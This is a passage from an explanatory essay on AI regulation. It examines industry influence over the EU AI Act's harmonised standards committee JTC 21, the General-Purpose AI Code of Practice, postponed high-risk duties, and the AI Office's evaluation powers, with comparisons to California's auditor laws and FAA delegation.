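Both Congress and the friendlier panel kept delegation because having the FAA do the work itself would have been slow and expensive. The agency would have had to hire and train specialists in every part of an aircraft, and most of them already worked for manufacturers. AI regulators face a worse shortage, and a model may be obsolete before a government has recruited a team to study it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 813, similarly argued that independent experts should update the standards because technical rules written into a statute could be out of date before they took effect.

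An independent verifier is less exposed to pressure than Boeing's delegates, because the developer can't cut an individual evaluator's pay. But the developer can usually end the verifier's contract, and California's laws have no equivalent of the penalties Congress created for interfering with delegates. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employee who reports the auditor for breaking the rules, but it doesn't penalize a developer that pressures the auditor or the employee.

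Delegation also needs a public body that can tell when private evaluators are wrong. The FAA had engineers who could sometimes do this, even if its managers didn't listen to them. California's agency can investigate a complaint about an auditor, but neither law requires an agency to repeat any of an auditor's work. California's agency could hire a second evaluator to recheck a sample of audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, if legislators gave it the money and a right of access to developers' models.

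## The European Union: who sits on the committees that write the rules

In the European Union, a private technical committee writes much of the detail of AI regulation, and its members include employees of the companies that must follow the rules. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in education, the workplace, the courts and critical infrastructure. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites estimates that 10–15% of AI systems are high-risk.

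The Act describes the duties of providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, in broad terms. For example, Article 9 says the risk that remains after a provider's precautions must be "acceptable", but gives no measure of acceptable risk. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, which come about in five steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.
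2. Their joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, drafts it.
3. CEN and CENELEC invite public comments on the draft, and then their national members vote.
4. The Commission checks the final text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers.

Companies can try to comply in other ways. But *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, notes that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. It also cites a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that these standards are part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

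Most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own products without an outside evaluator. The standard then largely determines what the company looks for and what counts as a pass. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the drafting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a system could still do harm even if the company had completed every prescribed step for finding and reducing bias.

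### Drafting by experts, voting by countries

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in 2021. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). National standards bodies appoint the experts, but the experts speak for themselves and their employers in the working groups that draft the text, where they try to reach consensus. National delegations make strategic decisions and vote on finished drafts, following positions that each country settles in a "mirror committee" at home. The final vote is weighted, so a large country's vote counts for more than a small country's.

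A company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch if it pays the membership fees. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seeing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising they all had the same line manager.

Suppose a working group of twelve is deciding whether providers of hiring software "shall" or "should" measure errors separately for each ethnic group. Only "shall" creates a requirement. Five members prefer "should". Four of them are employees of one software company, appointed through Germany, France, Ireland and the Netherlands, and the fifth is a consultant whom the company pays, appointed through another country. A trade unionist and two academics from different universities want "shall", and the other four members say little.

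The chair hears support for "should" from five countries, but all of it comes from one company. Three separate organisations want the stricter word. If the group settles on "should", the company gets its wording without a vote. The national delegations can still object, but the union would have to persuade them to reopen the text. The company's employees also sit on four of the mirror committees that instruct the delegations. Weighting the votes would not help much, because two of those committees are in Germany and France, whose votes would count heavily.

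Trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses each have an officially recognised organisation on JTC 21. These organisations receive EU money but have no vote. According to the European Commission, the average yearly grants range from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses, and cover all their standards work, not only AI. A large company can more easily spare staff for years of meetings. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

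### How many members work for companies

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on JTC 21, or whom colleagues described as doing so, and added a few from conference programmes and similar pages. It also looked at the few national committees that publish their membership.

| Committee | Companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, 143 people identified | 78, including 24 consultants (55%) | 23, including think tanks (16%) | 13 (9%) |
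| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom, 89 members | More than half | About a fifth | 2 members |
| Netherlands, 52 members | 30 members | Not given | Fewer than the branches of Philips |

Britain still helps set European standards, although it has left the EU. These lists may understate the imbalance, because many members do little. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards.

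The count covers 143 experts, fewer than half of JTC 21 if the committee has more than 300. Consultants may be more likely than civil servants to mention their membership on LinkedIn, because they look for clients there, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such differences between groups. The count is better evidence that companies dominate the committee than that the largest technology firms do. At least eleven of the 143, or about 8%, were current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon or Google, and more than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies.

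The evidence that the largest firms have disproportionate influence comes mainly from interviews and from the positions their employees hold. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a plenary meeting of JTC 21 at the company's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. Heads of delegation must present the position agreed nationally, so they can't simply vote as their employers wish, but they can influence the discussion that produces that position.

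In January 2025 the European Commission told the researchers that most participants came from industry, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it cited a questionnaire by a JTC 21 task group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may differ because of how they classify consultants. Sixty-five people in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, or 45%, came from neither companies nor consultancies. If the sample's 24 consultants had described themselves as independents, that group would have included 89 people, or 62%. The questionnaire results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so the public can't check how many people answered or how they described themselves.

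The Commission doesn't hold a list of the experts' employers. The platform some of its officials can use shows only which national body appointed each expert. In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. However, their rules keep working documents internal. When participants use information that isn't in the official minutes, they also may not reveal who else attended, or whom those people work for, without those people's consent.

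Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and much of the necessary expertise. That is a good reason not to copy the whole rule, but it doesn't apply to disclosure. A public register of employers and consultants' clients wouldn't exclude anyone, and would have shown the people in the invented working group that one company accounted for five voices. The Commission also wants to assess how more disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, which involves selling standards.

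The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint in September 2025. In her April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but she was still concerned about the secrecy of agendas, minutes and membership. At the end of November, her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission for more openness.

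### The dispute over the first standard

JTC 21 bases some of its standards on international texts. An agreement with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC gives priority to these texts where they meet European requirements. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international texts, and six of the editors represented companies. Civil society groups with a seat on JTC 21 don't automatically get one on the international committee.

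One of the international texts, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. An expert who sat on both committees said that large American technology companies pushed for it to become the European standard on quality management, which covers the procedures a provider uses to ensure its systems comply with the law. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also editing JTC 21's work on the subject.

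Other members objected that the AI Act is about products, whereas the international text is about organisations. The Act also defines risk in terms of people's health, safety and rights, while the international text defines it in terms of the organisation. Suppose a company finds that its hiring software wrongly rejects 200 qualified women a year, and that fixing it would cost €3 million. Under the international definition, the company might treat the cost and the rejections as separate risks and decide not to fix the error, but under the Act, the cost doesn't make the harm acceptable.

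The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this purpose. After an argument that delayed the work by more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The chair of the working group responsible came from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. The resulting standard, EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act in October 2026. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with the Act's rules on quality management.

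By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this account contains evidence that industry tried to obtain a more convenient rule, though it rests on an anonymous participant. The attempt failed in its main aim even though company members held a majority. EN 18286 might still contain smaller concessions, but outsiders would need the working drafts and minutes to find them and learn who asked for them.

### Late standards and postponed duties

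The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 only EN 18286 was finished, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that the parliament updated that month.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said this was "not about backing down from the rules" but about having standards and guidelines ready first (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The proposal linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This would have given a committee with many company employees some influence over when the law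 began to bind their companies.

Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) attributes the change to practical problems, including late standards and some countries' slowness in naming enforcement authorities. With fixed dates, companies no longer gain extra time if JTC 21 falls further behind.

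They did gain 16 months for stand-alone systems, and some products may gain much more. The Act generally doesn't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider later changes them significantly. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities will still have to comply eventually.

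There is little evidence that large companies deliberately slowed JTC 21 down, though some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected this and thought the companies would rather write standards at the international level. Companies certainly lobbied for lighter rules, but the best-documented delay came from a dispute in which the Commission agreed with their opponents. Members who refused to accept a weak text also delayed the standard.

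If a remaining standard turns out badly, the European Commission can refuse to publish a reference to it in the Official Journal, in which case the standard creates no presumption of compliance. The Commission can also issue guidance to fill a gap. Article 41 of the Act lets it write "common specifications" to substitute for a missing or inadequate standard. In February 2026 it had no plan to write any, but was willing to reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. After the Commission publishes a reference, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

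Under common specifications, the Commission would decide the technical requirements instead of JTC 21. Companies would lose their direct role in drafting but could still lobby officials. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, found that business groups accounted for 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations for 16%, according to a Soares article from April 2026.

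### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's current work doesn't cover the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested standards for those duties. It directs these companies to a Code of Practice instead, though following the Code doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. The voluntary Code came out on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and a delay of about two months, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

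Company employees had less direct control over the text of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice than they have on JTC 21, where member companies can write parts of a standard themselves. In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts ran four working groups, collected comments from roughly 1,000 participants through plenary sessions and workshops, and wrote the text.

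But model developers also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, without other participants. If 1,000 people shared a two-hour plenary equally, each would have about seven seconds to speak, while ten developers sharing a two-hour workshop would have twelve minutes each.

In April 2025, Euronews (2025) covered a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The report, which drew on interviews and lobbying papers, concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that allegedly had privileged access. Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, alleged that the Commission had also given a few leading American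 companies special access late in the process.

There was a case for meeting the developers separately. They know which tests they can run and how long these take, and a voluntary code achieves little if no developer signs it. The Commission makes a similar argument about JTC 21, whose standards companies will have to use. However, a developer that can refuse to sign already has bargaining power, and a private meeting lets it use that power where critics can't respond. Published minutes would have reduced this problem without excluding the developers. They would also have helped to establish whether a company's comments changed a particular clause, since the meetings alone don't prove that they did.

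The two campaign groups also objected to the consultancies that the Commission hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported in June 2025 that the groups were taking a complaint to the Ombudsman, alleging conflicts of interest at these firms. Even if the thirteen experts were entirely independent, they could still depend on such contractors if, for instance, the contractors summarised a thousand participants' comments for them.

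The American government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. This lobbying was open, and the Commission could reject it, but the developers stood to benefit whether or not they had asked for help.

The Code matters to outside evaluators because, as Koivula and Tlaie note, it sets out when a developer must have an independent assessment. The final text requires outside evaluators for models that could pose large-scale dangers, which the Act calls systemic risks. It specifies that the evaluators should have expertise in the relevant danger, experience testing models and good security.

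A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe, for the danger in question, as another model that has already gone through the process. It can also do without them if it searched early enough and still failed to appoint anyone suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter a good deal in a profession of a few dozen organisations. Suppose a developer needs a biology team for six weeks, and the only two qualified teams in Europe and America are busy. A developer that searched honestly would find no one, but so would a developer whose terms were too restrictive for either team to accept. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would have to tell these cases apart and also judge which evaluators count as independent.

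### The Commission's own evaluators

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself if a company's documents don't settle whether it complies, or if the model may pose a systemic risk. The Office can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Britain's AI Security Institute can't require developers to submit to evaluation or provide access.

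The Office needs people who can use that access. Its staff already assess JTC 21's drafts. In early 2026, seven European Commission officials were registered as observers on the committee, five of them from the Office's unit for regulation and compliance. They advise on the law but don't write the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from that unit, other Commission departments and the Commission's in-house research centre reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail.

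They used a checklist with some demanding criteria: tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should apply to the product rather than to the company's competence or resources. But checking a draft against a list takes a different skill from getting a model to reveal a dangerous ability, and the Office is competing with developers and other institutes for people who can do the latter.

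The Commission can hire outsiders, but they have conflicts of interest too. It had used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards in other fields. Ernst & Young works for companies in the industry and has people on JTC 21, so it might have judged text that its own staff had helped to write. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about this, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

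The Office also has a contract with METR, which depends on developers for access to unreleased models. If METR evaluated a model for the Office under Article 92, the developer would have to provide access for that evaluation. But METR might still worry about losing access for its other work.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a formal alert, and the Commission can appoint panel members or other outside experts to carry out an evaluation. Under Article 68 of the Act, the Commission selects the panel for scientific or technical expertise and for independence from any provider of AI. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publicly declare their interests. An expert who drafts a standard on JTC 21 has no such duty, and may work for a company that will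 have to follow the standard.

These rules protect the panel better against companies than against the Commission, which chooses the members and decides whether to act on an alert. The Commission also wants to help European AI businesses and must deal with an American government that dislikes some of its digital rules. It could therefore have reasons unrelated to the evidence for not acting on an alert. Article 92 doesn't itself require the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds, so the public might learn of an evaluation only if it led to a fine or a restriction on the model.
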